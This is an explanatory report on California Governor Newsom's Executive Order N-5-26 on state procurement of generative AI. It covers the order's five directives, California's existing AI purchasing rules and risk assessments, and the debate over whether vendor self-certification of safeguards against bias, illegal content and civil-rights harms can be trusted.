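# California's Executive Order N-5-26 on buying and using AI

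## What does Executive Order N-5-26 say?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026. It instructs California state agencies on buying and using artificial intelligence. It deals mainly with generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images, video, audio or code, and much of it concerns procurement, or how the government chooses suppliers and buys goods and services. Newsom told agencies to propose statements that would-be suppliers could sign about their safeguards, and to propose changes to the rules for excluding contractors. He also told them to check federal decisions that label a company a security risk, expand the state's own use of GenAI, and write guidance on marking AI-made images and video.

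The order gave agencies 120 days to do most of this. *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the deadline as July 28, 2026. Much of the work due by then was advice to the governor or to other agencies. The order does not by itself change what a company must do to win a state contract.

The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* opens with recitals, or "whereas" clauses, that give Newsom's reasons for the order. He wrote that generative AI could help the state catch fraud and speed up scientific research, but could also lead to mass surveillance, manipulation of information and violations of civil rights. In the most important recital, he calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior".

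### What a governor's order can and cannot do

California's constitution gives the governor the "supreme executive power" of the state and the duty to see that officials carry out the law. The governor can exercise that power through written executive orders. In *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), the California Attorney General, quoting a 1980 analysis, described an executive order as a formal directive that guides subordinate officers in enforcing the law. The governor does not need a specific statute to authorize each order. But the constitution also forbids one branch of government to exercise another's powers, so the Attorney General concluded that a governor cannot use an order to amend a statute or qualify how it operates.

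Emergencies are an exception. The California Court of Appeal held in *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021) that the state's Emergency Services Act lets a governor issue "quasi-legislative" orders in an emergency. Two legislators had sued over an order Newsom issued during the COVID-19 pandemic that displaced parts of the state's election law. Newsom issued N-5-26 under only the general authority of his office, without invoking an emergency. He limited the new supplier statements to what is "consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations". If the agencies wanted something those statutes rule out, the Legislature would have to change the law first.

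The order also instructs state officials and puts no duties on private firms. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026), found no immediately binding obligations for companies, and Ropes & Gray, in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), called the order "legally modest in its ambition". Akin Gump wrote in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that it "does not have the force of law". That is right about companies, but it understates how much weight a governor's written instruction carries with the department heads who answer to him. Baker Botts expected the agencies to take actions that "will bind companies operating GenAI within the state". This seems too broad, because a contract term binds the company that signs the contract, and a firm that never sells to the state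 would not be subject to it.

The order closes with a standard disclaimer that it creates no rights or benefits enforceable against the state. Under this disclaimer, a vendor or resident who thinks an agency has ignored the order's instructions or missed its deadline cannot sue under the order.

### The agencies that must act

All the departments that Newsom named are part of the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). Government Code section 12803.2 places four of them there: the Department of General Services (DGS), the Department of Technology (CDT), the Department of Human Resources (CalHR) and the Office of Data and Innovation (ODI). GovOps, whose secretary is Nick Maduros, describes its job as overseeing the improvement of state government. The departments of Technology, Human Resources and General Services support every department in the executive branch.

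The California Department of General Services' *Responsibilities and Authority* (2018), a page of the State Administrative Manual, divides control over information technology purchases between DGS and CDT. CDT sets procurement policy for all technology purchases, as well as the procedures for technology projects when it conducts the purchasing itself. DGS sets the procedures for all other technology purchases, maintains the State Contracting Manual and decides, in consultation with CDT, which agencies may buy technology on their own. A new requirement for AI suppliers would affect both policy and procedure, which is probably why Newsom gave that task to the two departments jointly.

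Under the order, the State Chief Information Security Officer (state CISO) must judge whether a federal finding against a company is proper. The state CISO heads the Office of Information Security within the California Department of Technology (CDT). According to CDT, the office writes the state's security and privacy policies for information technology and can require an independent security assessment of any entity. Under the California Government Code, the governor appoints the office's chief, who serves at the governor's pleasure and reports to the Director of Technology. DLA Piper calls the CISO's role under the order an "independent review", and it is independent of the federal government, though the governor can replace the reviewer at will. Vitaliy Panych left the post in late July, around the order's deadline, after seven years, and Newsom chose Mike Marshall to succeed him, as Industry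 Insider – California reported in *Agency Information Officer Is California's Next State CISO*.

### The five directives

| Directive | Who must act | What they must produce | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vendor certifications | DGS and CDT | Recommendations to the governor for new certifications | July 28, 2026 | Agencies "shall" submit recommendations; the certifications "may" enter state contracting |
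| 2. Federal supply-chain risk designations | State CISO; then DGS and CDT, if the CISO finds a designation improper | A review of any new designation; joint guidance on buying from the company | None | CISO "shall" review designations; DGS and CDT "will" issue guidance; CISO "may" review other federal procurement changes |
| 3. Contractor responsibility | GovOps, in consultation with DGS and CDT | Recommendations to the governor on any reforms needed | July 28, 2026 | "Shall" |
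| 4. State use of GenAI | GovOps, including CDT, ODI, DGS and CalHR | Six tasks: staff access to vetted tools, shared best practices, an updated State Digital Strategy, a pilot app or website, more training, a data minimization toolkit | July 28, 2026 | "Shall" |
| 5. Watermarking | CDT, in collaboration with GovOps | Best-practice guidance for departments and agencies | July 28, 2026 | "Shall" |

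A vendor certification is a signed statement by a would-be supplier about its policies and safeguards, in this case against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The company attests to these itself, without an outside check. Newsom asked for certifications "allowing" suppliers to attest. The law firm DLA Piper takes this to mean that attestation would be mandatory, but the wording leaves the Department of General Services (DGS) and the California Department of Technology (CDT) free to recommend making it mandatory or voluntary.

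A supply-chain risk designation is a federal finding that a company's product endangers government systems, and it restricts the product's use in federal work. The Pentagon applied one to the AI company Anthropic in February 2026. If California's chief information security officer concludes that a new designation is improper, the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology must issue guidance so that state agencies can still easily buy from the company. This is the only directive in the order without a 120-day deadline, because the duty arises each time the federal government designates a company.

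Contractor responsibility is the legal test of whether a bidder is fit to hold a public contract. Newsom wants the state to avoid companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. He asked GovOps for "any reforms" needed to do this, so GovOps could answer that no reforms are needed.

The fourth directive is the most practical. An agency can clearly show whether it has produced the strategy, the pilot and the toolkit by a given date, but it is much harder to hold an agency to a deadline for "expand trainings" and "share best practices."

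Watermarks are visible or hidden marks showing that someone used AI to make or alter an image or video. CDT's guidance is for state departments. It must fit industry practice and two sections of the AI Transparency Act, California's 2024 law on labelling AI-made images, video and audio.

The deadline is also hard to check from outside. DGS, CDT and GovOps must send their recommendations on certifications and contractor responsibility to the governor, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish them. A lack of public information after July 28 is therefore poor evidence that an agency missed the deadline, and no evidence that the agency met it. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom's later AI order of September 18, lists the guidelines, reports and pilots that followed from his first GenAI order in 2023, but repeats only the aims of N-5-26.

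### The press release and the text

The governor's office announced the order under the headline *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*. According to the release, the order would "raise the bar" for AI companies that want state business and would aim to ensure that they "meet strong standards". The order itself requests recommendations about certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes", but it sets no such standards. The summary at the top of the release is more accurate, saying that Newsom acted "to explore stronger AI standards".

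The release and the order also differ in other details. According to the release, GovOps will develop a plan for new contracting processes that vet companies. Under the order, DGS and CDT recommend certifications, and GovOps separately reviews the exclusion rules, a task the release doesn't mention. The release refers to models that "lack technology to prevent such bias", while the order refers to models that "lack governance to reduce the risk of such harmful bias", a looser test that a company might meet with a written policy. The release also says the state can "separate its procurement authorization process from the federal government's if needed". The order provides only for a review of particular designations, guidance on buying from the companies concerned, and an option for the CISO to look at other federal procurement changes. The two documents roughly agree only on watermarking,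 with "recommendations and best practices" in one and "best practice guidance" in the other.

The dispute with the federal government appears almost entirely in the press release. The order never names Donald Trump or his administration, and it mentions the federal government only in the directive on supply-chain designations. The release also announced a statewide public consultation on AI and jobs through Engaged California, the state's online deliberation program. No directive in the order requires this consultation.

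Some descriptions of the order overstated its immediate effect. StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government, reported that the order "requires companies seeking state government contracts to demonstrate" how their systems reduce risks. But no company had to demonstrate anything new on March 30. Companies would have to do so only if DGS and CDT recommended a compulsory certification and the state wrote it into its contracting rules. By May 21, the California Governor's Office (2026) was saying that the March order had "strengthened civil rights and privacy" in the state's AI procurement, although the recommendations were not due for almost another ten weeks.

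### Which public bodies and contracts the order reaches

Newsom addressed the order to GovOps and its departments, and the resulting guidance is for "departments and agencies", which he did not define. The phrase most naturally refers to the agencies under the governor. CDT's instructions for buying GenAI office tools, *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services SITeS Procurement Process*, already make a similar distinction, with one set of steps for entities under the governor's authority and another for all other state entities. For the first group, CDT relies on Government Code section 11546.1, whose list includes the Transportation Agency, the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation and the Health and Human Services Agency.

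California voters elect several executive officers separately from the governor, including the Attorney General, the Controller and the Treasurer, according to the State Assembly's handbook chapter *The Executive Branch*. Lawyers disagree about how far a governor can command these officers. *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order*, a post on the California Constitution Center's SCOCAblog, argues that the governor prevails in a conflict over executive policy, but grants that he cannot remove these officers and that they could challenge him in court. N-5-26 does not raise this question, because Newsom gave none of them a task.

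The order also does not direct the courts or the Legislature, which are separate branches, or cities and counties. A city could copy any certification the state adopts, but the order does not require it to.

The order leaves existing contracts unchanged. Akin Gump reads it as forward-looking and notes that it does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The text supports this reading because the certifications are for entities "seeking to do business" with California. A company partway through a multi-year contract would face a new certification requirement only when it next sought state business, and only if the state had added one to the process by then.

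## How did California buy AI before the order?

Any certification that results from N-5-26 will add to purchasing rules that California wrote between 2023 and 2025. Newsom started that work when he signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6, 2023.

### The 2023 order and the rules that followed

Newsom set more deadlines for much the same group of departments in the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023). GovOps, DGS, CDT and the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center had until January 2024 to issue guidelines on buying and using GenAI. The first three had until January 2025 to update the state's purchasing procedures and contract terms. CDT had to build "sandboxes", or closed testing environments, by March 2024. By July 2024, agencies had to consider pilot projects and offer their staff training. Departments also had to list their high-risk uses of GenAI.

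The state missed both purchasing deadlines by some weeks. GovOps announced the guidelines on March 21, 2024 (*California releases GenAI guidelines*, 2024). The new, binding contract terms took effect on February 20, 2025, more than 17 months after the governor signed the earlier order. Newsom set no date in N-5-26 for putting the new certifications into contracts.

GovOps's *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024) distinguishes intentional purchases, in which a department sets out to buy GenAI, from incidental ones, in which it buys something else and GenAI turns out to be a component. Software companies were already adding GenAI to products the state used, so every department had to prepare for incidental purchases. Each had to assign an executive, usually its chief information officer (CIO), to monitor GenAI. It also had to send executives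 and purchasing staff to training and review its policy on what employees may do with the tools. For an intentional purchase, a department also had to identify the problem it was trying to solve, assess the risks and test the tool before deploying it.

The guidelines' definition of GenAI excludes machine learning and decision-support software that does not generate content. This is probably why, as CalMatters (2024) reported, the guidelines would not have stopped the state from wrongly flagging unemployment claims. Amy Tong, then the GovOps secretary, replied that this did not make the guidelines weak. She and the state's chief technology officer compared the contract rules to the introduction or table of contents of a book and said more would come later in the year.

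DGS turned the guidelines into purchasing procedure the day they came out. *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases (IT & Non-IT)* (2024) gave departments until April 30, 2024, to adopt the new steps and required each department's designated purchasing contact to take a training course. The pilots followed a separate procedure. According to a state notice on the bid-listing site BidNet Direct, DGS planned five requests for ideas, each based on a problem an agency had described. Companies would test their tools in CDT's sandbox for about six months, for a nominal payment.

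CDT announced the permanent rules in February 2025 in Technology Letter 25-01, *Information Technology (IT) Policies for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*. The most important are section 4986 of the State Administrative Manual, which sets GenAI policy, and a revised chapter of the State Contracting Manual, with instructions for purchasing staff on how to carry out that policy.

### Buying a chatbot for a benefits office

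Suppose that in early 2026 a state department that pays income assistance wanted a chatbot on its website to answer questions about eligibility.

The department's staff would first have to determine whether the product was GenAI. A chatbot counts as GenAI if it composes its answers with a language model, but not if it picks from scripted replies. The department might also acquire a GenAI chatbot without seeking one, because a bidder for a call-center contract offers it or an existing supplier adds it through a contract amendment. The State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI* requires the department to assess the risk in either case. If the department knows from the start that it is buying GenAI, purchasing staff need the CIO's confirmation before they invite bids. DGS's *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025) lets them record this with an email in the contract file.

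The department might want to try the chatbot first. Section 4986.6, in the State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, requires departments under the governor to run every GenAI proof of concept in a CDT-approved sandbox, away from live systems and with public data only. The trial chatbot could use published eligibility rules but not real case files. The department would have to check its accuracy and deal with bias and invented answers at this stage. The next version, a basic working product, goes into an approved production environment, though testing still happens separately. Section 4986.6 does not require a proof of concept, so a department buying a finished product could apparently skip the sandbox. The 2024 guidelines would still require it to test the product before deployment.

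Before awarding the contract, the department completes form SIMM 5305-F, CDT's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The CIO describes the product, the work it will do and the safeguards around it. The department's information security officer then rates the harm that would follow if someone leaked the data, altered it or made the system unavailable. Both officials sign the form, and since August 2025 the CIO has also had to confirm that the department's labor relations officer has reviewed it.

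The department assesses the tool by its security rating, the type of data and the use. The highest of the three sets the overall level.

| Risk level | Typical reasons | Example in a benefits office | What the department must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No personal or confidential data, and either no role in decisions or an expert check against the original data | A tool that summarizes published rules for staff | File the form with CDT; the purchase can proceed unless CDT wants a consultation |
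| Moderate | A public-facing system, or impersonal data that feeds decisions about public programs | A chatbot that answers general questions | File the form, complete its second part and consult CDT before award |
| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions affecting public safety | A chatbot that looks up a claimant's case | The same steps as for moderate risk |

A benefits chatbot would be hard to keep at moderate risk. Claimants will type their names, incomes and case numbers into it whether or not the department wants them to, and processing personal information makes a tool high risk. CDT also lists eligibility assessments for income assistance among its moderate examples, but a real assessment needs data about a particular household, which would make it high risk. Both levels lead to the same consultation, so the difference matters less than it may seem. Section 4986.9 requires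 the department to seek that consultation before awarding the contract, but does not mention approval by CDT.

In the second part of the form, the CIO goes through 20 minimum safeguards. For example, the office must be able to provide the same level of service if the chatbot fails, and the tool must be opted out of features that would use its data to train commercial models. The safeguards also bar improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. The first safeguard, human verification of the output, is hard to apply to a chatbot because no clerk can check an answer that appears within seconds. CDT suggests measures that can partly replace this check, such as validated answers to common questions, links to the source material and rules for passing complicated cases to a person. The department must also explain how people can correct or appeal an error.

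Claimants are unlikely to see the completed forms, because the California Department of Technology treats them as confidential and notes that they may be exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

After the award, the department records the purchase in the state's accounting system with "GenAI" at the start of the item description. A contract manager must keep checking the chatbot for bias, false answers and decisions that need a human.

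SB 896, the state's 2024 GenAI Accountability Act, also gives the department a duty to the people using the chatbot. When a department uses GenAI to communicate with someone about government services, it must include a disclaimer saying so and explain how to reach a human employee. Section 4986.10 adds a way to opt out and speak to a real person. These are duties of the state agency, though the vendor may have to build the notice into its product.

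### What vendors had to disclose

From March 2024, bidders had to return a GenAI factsheet, form STD 1000, with every bid. The July 2024 version, DGS's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), required a company using GenAI to give each model's name, version and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), along with the product's owner, a description, the intended uses and the subject area. The company also had to explain how the system was "not adversely affecting" decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The form had no field for training data or test results. A company that used no GenAI ticked "no" and signed.

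Technology Letter 25-01 replaced the factsheet, less than a year after its introduction, with a standard clause that purchasing staff may not alter. The clause requires bidders to notify the state in writing if what they deliver will include GenAI, or if they will use GenAI on work that "materially impacts" a state system, risk to the state or performance of the contract. Material uses include writing source code, examining non-public data and drafting reports that no human reviews. The state may disqualify bidders that fail to give the required notice.

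In *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), DGS's lawyers described the change as making the bidder responsible for notification. This relieved companies with nothing important to report, but made a missing notice harder to interpret. Under the old form, a company had to sign a "no" answer. Now a bid without a notice could come from a company that uses no GenAI, considers its use immaterial, or has failed to report it. Under the clause, a company must disclose that it will supply or use GenAI, but the clause doesn't specify what else the notice should contain.

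Some departments filled that gap with their own forms. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025) covers how the GenAI tool fits into the work, who will have access to it and what data it will handle. Its sample answers describe a fictional drug-counseling contractor whose software drafts treatment plans from patients' histories. CalRecycle, the state recycling department, asks for the names of the GenAI vendor and product in its *(GenAI) Reporting & Questionnaire*. A company selling the same chatbot to several departments could therefore face different questions from each.

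DGS also added GenAI terms to the state's standard contracts. Under *Updated General Provisions to Incorporate GenAI Contract Terms* (2025), these terms apply to every contract from February 20, 2025, and to older contracts when a department next amends them. DGS and CDT had discussed draft language with suppliers at an online forum, according to Industry Insider's *DGS Alerts Tech Vendors to New GenAI Rules in State Contracts*. One draft, *Generative AI ITGP*, would have made contractors liable for harmful "hallucinations", or false output with no basis in real data, and barred them from training GenAI on non-public state data without written permission. It would also have required the GenAI they supplied to be "equitable, non-discriminatory" and reasonably well designed to avoid unlawful effects.

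Because the benefits chatbot would be a moderate- or high-risk tool, CDT's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) would place further duties on its contractor. The contractor must measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of both the training data and the output over time, and share the results and the underlying data when the state requests them. The state can audit either on reasonable notice. These duties go well beyond self-description, but the provisions set no threshold for acceptable bias and leave the contractor to find "suitable metrics". DGS's State Contracting Manual also leaves some doubt about when the provisions apply, because it requires them at these risk levels but then has the CIO and CDT apply them case by case.

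Outside checks are stricter for security. For cloud services that need at least moderate security controls, DGS's *Information Technology General Provisions Cloud Computing Services* (2025) normally requires the contractor to pay for an annual audit of its data centers and services. The state can also run its own vulnerability scans.

### Certifications that contractors already sign

Companies were making sworn statements to California long before it bought GenAI. A company official signs DGS's *Contractor Certification Clauses* (2017) under penalty of perjury. The clauses cover the state's nondiscrimination requirements, a drug-free workplace and, for contracts of $100,000 or more, its contracting rules on domestic partners and gender identity. The company also certifies that federal courts have not held it in contempt more than once in the past two years for defying orders to comply with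 the National Labor Relations Board. That clause is a small precedent for N-5-26's plan to reject companies based on court findings.

A separate statement covers civil rights. In the version used by the state's volunteering office, California Volunteers' *CA Civil Rights Laws Certification* (2023), the contractor certifies, also under penalty of perjury, that it complies with the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by businesses, and with the Fair Employment and Housing Act. The certification does not mention the behavior of the contractor's products.

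The consequences of a false statement depend on the clause. Perjury requires that the signer knew the statement was untrue, which is hard to prove for a broad claim of compliance. DGS's form is most specific about the drug-free workplace clause. If a department determines that the company certified falsely or failed to do what it promised, the state may suspend payments, end the contract and refuse the company future awards. The form lists no such penalties for the nondiscrimination clause. The penalties for violating N-5-26's certifications may matter as much as what companies promise in them.

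### The model developer's conduct

Most of these rules concern the product a department is buying and the job it will do, but some also cover the developer's practices. For moderate- and high-risk tools, section 4986.9 has departments check a supplier's bias mitigation practices and obtain documentation on how it developed and trained the system, including where the datasets came from. Since January 1, 2026, a separate law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about their training data, as the law firm Weil explains in *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025). That duty applies whether or not they sell to the state.

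But a department did not have to find out how a developer behaved outside the contract. It could buy the benefits chatbot without learning whether the developer had a policy to stop its models from producing child sexual abuse material for other customers, or sold the same technology for unlawful surveillance. The developer might not even be a party to the contract. If a small software company built the chatbot on another firm's model, only the small company would report the third-party GenAI and sign the certifications.

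The certifications that N-5-26 proposes would address some of this. California has already made suppliers answer for conduct further up the supply chain. Under the "sweatfree" clause in the 2017 form, a company selling uniforms to the state swears that no forced or sweatshop labor went into them, even if someone else ran the factory, and agrees to give officials reasonable access to its records.

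## What would AI vendors have to certify?

The first directive of Newsom's order describes new certifications in which prospective vendors would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" for protecting public safety and preventing "the misuse of their technologies". The certifications would cover illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, and DGS and CDT may add other subjects. The order includes no questions, form or standard for a passing answer.

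A company can "attest" just by signing, as it does on most of California's existing certifications. To "explain," it would have to describe what it does, and a purchasing officer could find the description thin or later compare it with the company's conduct. But both verbs apply to policies and safeguards, so a company with a detailed policy and a badly biased model could sign truthfully.

The word "misuse" also doesn't fit some of these subjects well. Someone who makes sexual images of a classmate with an image generator is plainly misusing it. But a hiring tool that marks down older applicants may be working as its owner set it up. If police track protesters with a product designed for tracking people, the seller may not regard that as misuse. DGS and CDT would have to decide whether a company is responsible for its own conduct, its customers' conduct or both.

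### Illegal content, bias and civil rights

Illegal content is the narrowest subject. The order's examples are child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of people who did not agree to them). A company could supply its rules for users, describe its filters and its screening of training data, and report how many accounts it has closed for violations. Test results would be harder to offer, because any test that got a model to produce child abuse images would create illegal material. The order covers the "exploitation or distribution" of illegal content but does not mention its creation. If a user generated such an image and never shared it, the model's developer might argue that the certification did not apply. Newsom also did not specify which jurisdiction's law applies, which matters for intimate images because the laws on them vary.

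To check for harmful bias, a company could run the same task on records from different groups and compare the system's error rates. It could also name the people who review the results and show what they changed. A written policy might satisfy the directive's wording on governance, but only testing provides evidence of whether a model displays bias.

Newsom left open which groups to compare, on which task, and how large a difference counts as harmful. Those choices can determine the answer. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in one group and 4% in another. Its maker can truthfully report that it clears at least 96% of honest claimants in both groups, while a critic can truthfully report that it wrongly flags one group twice as often. Federal buyers have their own rules on model neutrality, so a company that sells to both governments may have to word its answer with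 both in mind.

Civil rights and civil liberties are the broadest subject and the hardest to certify. Newsom listed free speech, voting, "human autonomy", and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance. A company could show which uses its contracts forbid, how it vets police and intelligence customers, and when it has cut a customer off. But the constitutional right to free speech mainly restrains governments, so it is unclear how a private developer would violate it. The requirement might mean that a developer should not help a government censor people, or that its chatbot should not refuse lawful political requests. A developer that tries to protect voting by blocking false claims about polling places could be accused of restricting speech. "Human autonomy" is even vaguer, because it is not a standard category of American civil rights law. It could cover manipulative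 chatbots, or decisions that no human reviews.

The directive also contains the words "as applicable", which would let a company skip questions that don't concern its product. For example, a maker of transcription software has little to explain about intimate images. But unless the state decides which questions apply, a company could also skip relevant ones it doesn't want to answer.

### What the order left to DGS and CDT

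The departments had to settle several practical questions that Newsom did not address. The table illustrates a light and a strict answer to each, neither of which comes from the order.

| Question | Light answer | Strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which purchases need a certification? | GenAI purchases above a set price | Every technology contract |
| Who signs? | The bidder | The bidder and the developer of the model |
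| Who checks the answers? | Purchasing staff confirm that the form is complete | CDT or an outside auditor tests them |
| How often must a company renew? | Never during the contract | Every year, and whenever the model changes |
| What does a false answer cost? | The bid | The contract, repayment and future eligibility |

The order's recitals are mostly about GenAI, but the directive refers to "entities seeking to do business" with the state. The law firm Wiley notes in *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* that this wording covers more than AI vendors. Ropes & Gray expected the recommendations to settle whether the certifications would cover systems other than GenAI. The scope matters most for civil rights. Face recognition and software that scores people for fraud risk raise questions of surveillance and discrimination more directly than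 most chatbots do, but a certification limited to GenAI would not cover them because they usually generate no content.

Vendors may also refuse to sign. In August 2025, DGS began letting departments buy commercial cloud software with a purchase order. It did so because it was hard to get vendors to sign contracts with the state's standard terms, according to DGS's *Meeting Recap* (2026) of February 19. Many AI tools are cloud software, so a new certification could meet the same resistance.

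DGS was already reorganizing its certifications when Newsom signed the order. The February recap describes a project to merge the documents that bidders must submit, such as the one required by the Darfur Contracting Act, which concerns business in Sudan. DGS was considering whether to add them to the general provisions of state contracts or combine them in a single document for vendors to sign. An AI certification could go in either place. A clause in the general provisions would be enough for a company to attest to its safeguards, but the company would need a form with room for answers to explain them to the state.

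The order sets no renewal period for certifications. Developers replace their models often, sometimes under the same product name. By the third year of a contract, a certification the vendor signed with its bid could describe a model that is no longer in use.

The state's rules on disclosing GenAI offer a starting point for penalties. In 2024, the California Department of General Services (DGS) warned that it would disqualify any bidder that did not submit the GenAI factsheet, and that failing to report GenAI could void the resulting contract. Under the current rule, in DGS's *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025), disqualification is possible but not automatic. Both versions were written for companies that conceal their use of GenAI, not for those that disclose it but misdescribe their safeguards.

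### A small firm fills in the form

A twelve-person firm might sell a permit assistant to a state department. The assistant reads applications to rebuild after a fire, tells applicants which documents are missing, and drafts notes for the employee who will decide. The firm built the web pages and wrote the instructions for the language model, but a large AI developer owns the model and charges the firm for each use.

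The firm can easily answer the question on illegal content. It can explain that its assistant accepts plans and forms and returns only text, describe how it screens uploaded files, and attach the developer's usage rules. But it cannot say from its own knowledge whether the developer's other products make abusive images.

Testing for bias takes more work. The firm writes 200 complete applications in fluent English, then rewrites each one in the English of someone still learning the language. The assistant wrongly reports missing documents in 6 of the fluent versions (3%) and 14 of the others (7%). With numbers this small, the gap could be partly due to chance. An employee will catch some of the errors, so the likely harm is that applications are delayed rather than refused. The firm could report the result and explain that it has added a second check. It still would not know whether the state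 regards this gap as harmful bias, and it would have to repeat the test when the developer updated the model.

On civil rights, the firm can explain that an employee makes every decision, that applicants can challenge mistakes, and that it does not sell their data. But the firm does not know whether the developer also sells the model to an agency that uses it for unlawful surveillance.

The outcome depends on what "their technologies" means. If the phrase covers only what the bidder built, the state gets useful answers about the permit pages and almost nothing about the model. If it also covers the model, a twelve-person firm must vouch for a company it cannot inspect, and may face penalties if it is wrong. It would be better for the developer to file one statement that every firm building on its model could cite. But a developer that reaches the state only through other firms may not count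 as an entity "seeking to do business" with California, so DGS and CDT would need some way to make it file, such as telling bidders to use only models whose developers have filed a statement.

The new certifications would cover a company's rules and conduct, while the state's old GenAI factsheet covered the model and its intended uses. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that began with the City of San José, offers a similar AI FactSheet that vendors fill in about a particular system. A department that wants to know whether the permit assistant works would still need these product details and, ideally, a test.

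### Can a company vouch for its own model?

In *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*, Daniel C. Kim, who ran DGS under two governors, doubts that certification can show a model is unbiased. He argues that bias appears in particular applications and data sets, under conditions nobody fully foresees. A vendor that certifies the absence of bias is therefore guaranteeing how its tool will behave after a department has configured it. Kim compares this to asking a carmaker to promise that drivers will not crash.

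The comparison is a good one, but American carmakers do certify their own vehicles. They declare that a car meets federal safety standards, which specify tests that anyone with the right equipment can repeat. People don't take this as a promise that the car will never crash. AI companies have no agreed set of tests to certify against, and the order does not create one.

Kim's objection also applies to a stronger promise than the one Newsom described, a promise about results that perhaps no company can honestly make. Under Newsom's description, companies would attest to their policies and safeguards, and a firm can know whether it has those. But that statement is much less informative, because nearly every company can make it.

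Several lawyers argue that the threat of punishment will keep companies honest. Ropes & Gray sees "meaningful accountability" in possible false-claims and fraud cases against companies that misrepresent their safeguards. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) makes the same argument and cites the California False Claims Act, which lets the state sue companies that knowingly use false statements to obtain public money. How much this helps depends on what a company has to write. A statement like "We maintain safeguards against harmful bias" is almost impossible to prove false, while "We test every new version in five languages, and our chief of safety reviews the results" is easy to check against the company's records. Companies' lawyers will presumably prefer the vaguer statement, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little unless DGS and CDT asked specific questions.

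Publishing companies' answers would also help, because competitors, reporters and the companies' own employees could then challenge them. California's experience with its own agencies suggests both that self-reporting is weak and that publishing the reports is useful. A state law required officials to report how they used automated systems in important decisions about people, and in 2025 they answered that they never did, which sources told CalMatters was startling. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that a year later the state admitted to high-risk uses, including systems it had failed to report. Vendors would have more to gain from a flattering answer than those agencies did, because they would be competing for contracts. Newsom did not instruct DGS or CDT to make companies' answers public.

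Kim would put more effort into testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector". Kim wants additional safeguards. Before a system goes live, he would have the department and the vendor test it together under realistic conditions, using representative data and measurable targets set in the contract. State technology projects already go through this kind of user acceptance testing. Kim thinks AI makes it cheaper, because software can draft test cases that analysts once spent weeks writing. After launch, the state would audit the system routinely. For example, it might test a risk-scoring tool on a new sample of cases every quarter. The system would also keep logs of how it reached its decisions, and the state would define when someone must read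 them.

California's special contract terms for riskier GenAI tools already require contractors to measure bias and let the state audit the results. Kim's version would add joint testing before launch and regularly scheduled audits afterwards. This would take staff time, and some departments lack the expertise, so he suggests an optional independent adviser for them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. The laws could eventually supply qualified outsiders, though GovOps has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organizations.

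Kim would offset the closer scrutiny partly by relaxing it elsewhere. He reports that routine, low-risk uses wait for months in the same approval queue as high-stakes ones, and that vendors must make disclosures even on contracts in which AI plays no meaningful role. Adding another form to every purchase would make both problems worse. Requiring a short attestation for low-risk tools, and testing and audits for systems that affect people's benefits or liberty, seems a better use of the state's limited attention than requiring the same certification from every vendor.

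It would also be easier on small vendors. The Pillsbury lawyers warn of "new compliance burdens and potential barriers to entry", though they also think certified companies may gain a competitive advantage. Ropes & Gray suggests that smaller companies might adopt the standards to give their products credibility. Both effects are plausible, but a large developer can spread the cost of its answers over hundreds of contracts, while the permit firm may have only one. The effect on small vendors also matters to the state, which sets goals for buying from small businesses. They made up 29.61% of its contracting in 2024–25, above the goal. A single statewide form could save small firms some work if it replaced the separate GenAI questionnaires that some departments use.

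### After the July deadline

The last known public record of the departments' work predates the deadline. According to DGS's *Meeting Recap* (2026) of May 14, DGS told state purchasing officials that it was developing "policy updates to promote responsible AI usage" with CDT. It also said that its project to merge bidder certifications was nearly complete and that it would release revised bidder instructions later in the year. It did not link those instructions to the order.

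As of early December 2026, no known public record shows that DGS and CDT delivered their recommendations or that Newsom adopted a new certification. The departments could have delivered the recommendations privately, but a certification that companies had to sign would have to appear in bid documents, and DGS would normally announce it to purchasing staff.

Newsom's office handled his next set of AI recommendations differently. His September order gave GovOps until November 16 to send him proposals on AI safety law, and did not require their publication. Two days after that deadline, his office released the full report and named its expert advisers in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The governor can therefore publish such advice quickly when he wants to. The purchasing recommendations may have been late, he may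 not have decided what to do with them, or they may have seemed less newsworthy than emergency shutdown powers for dangerous AI.

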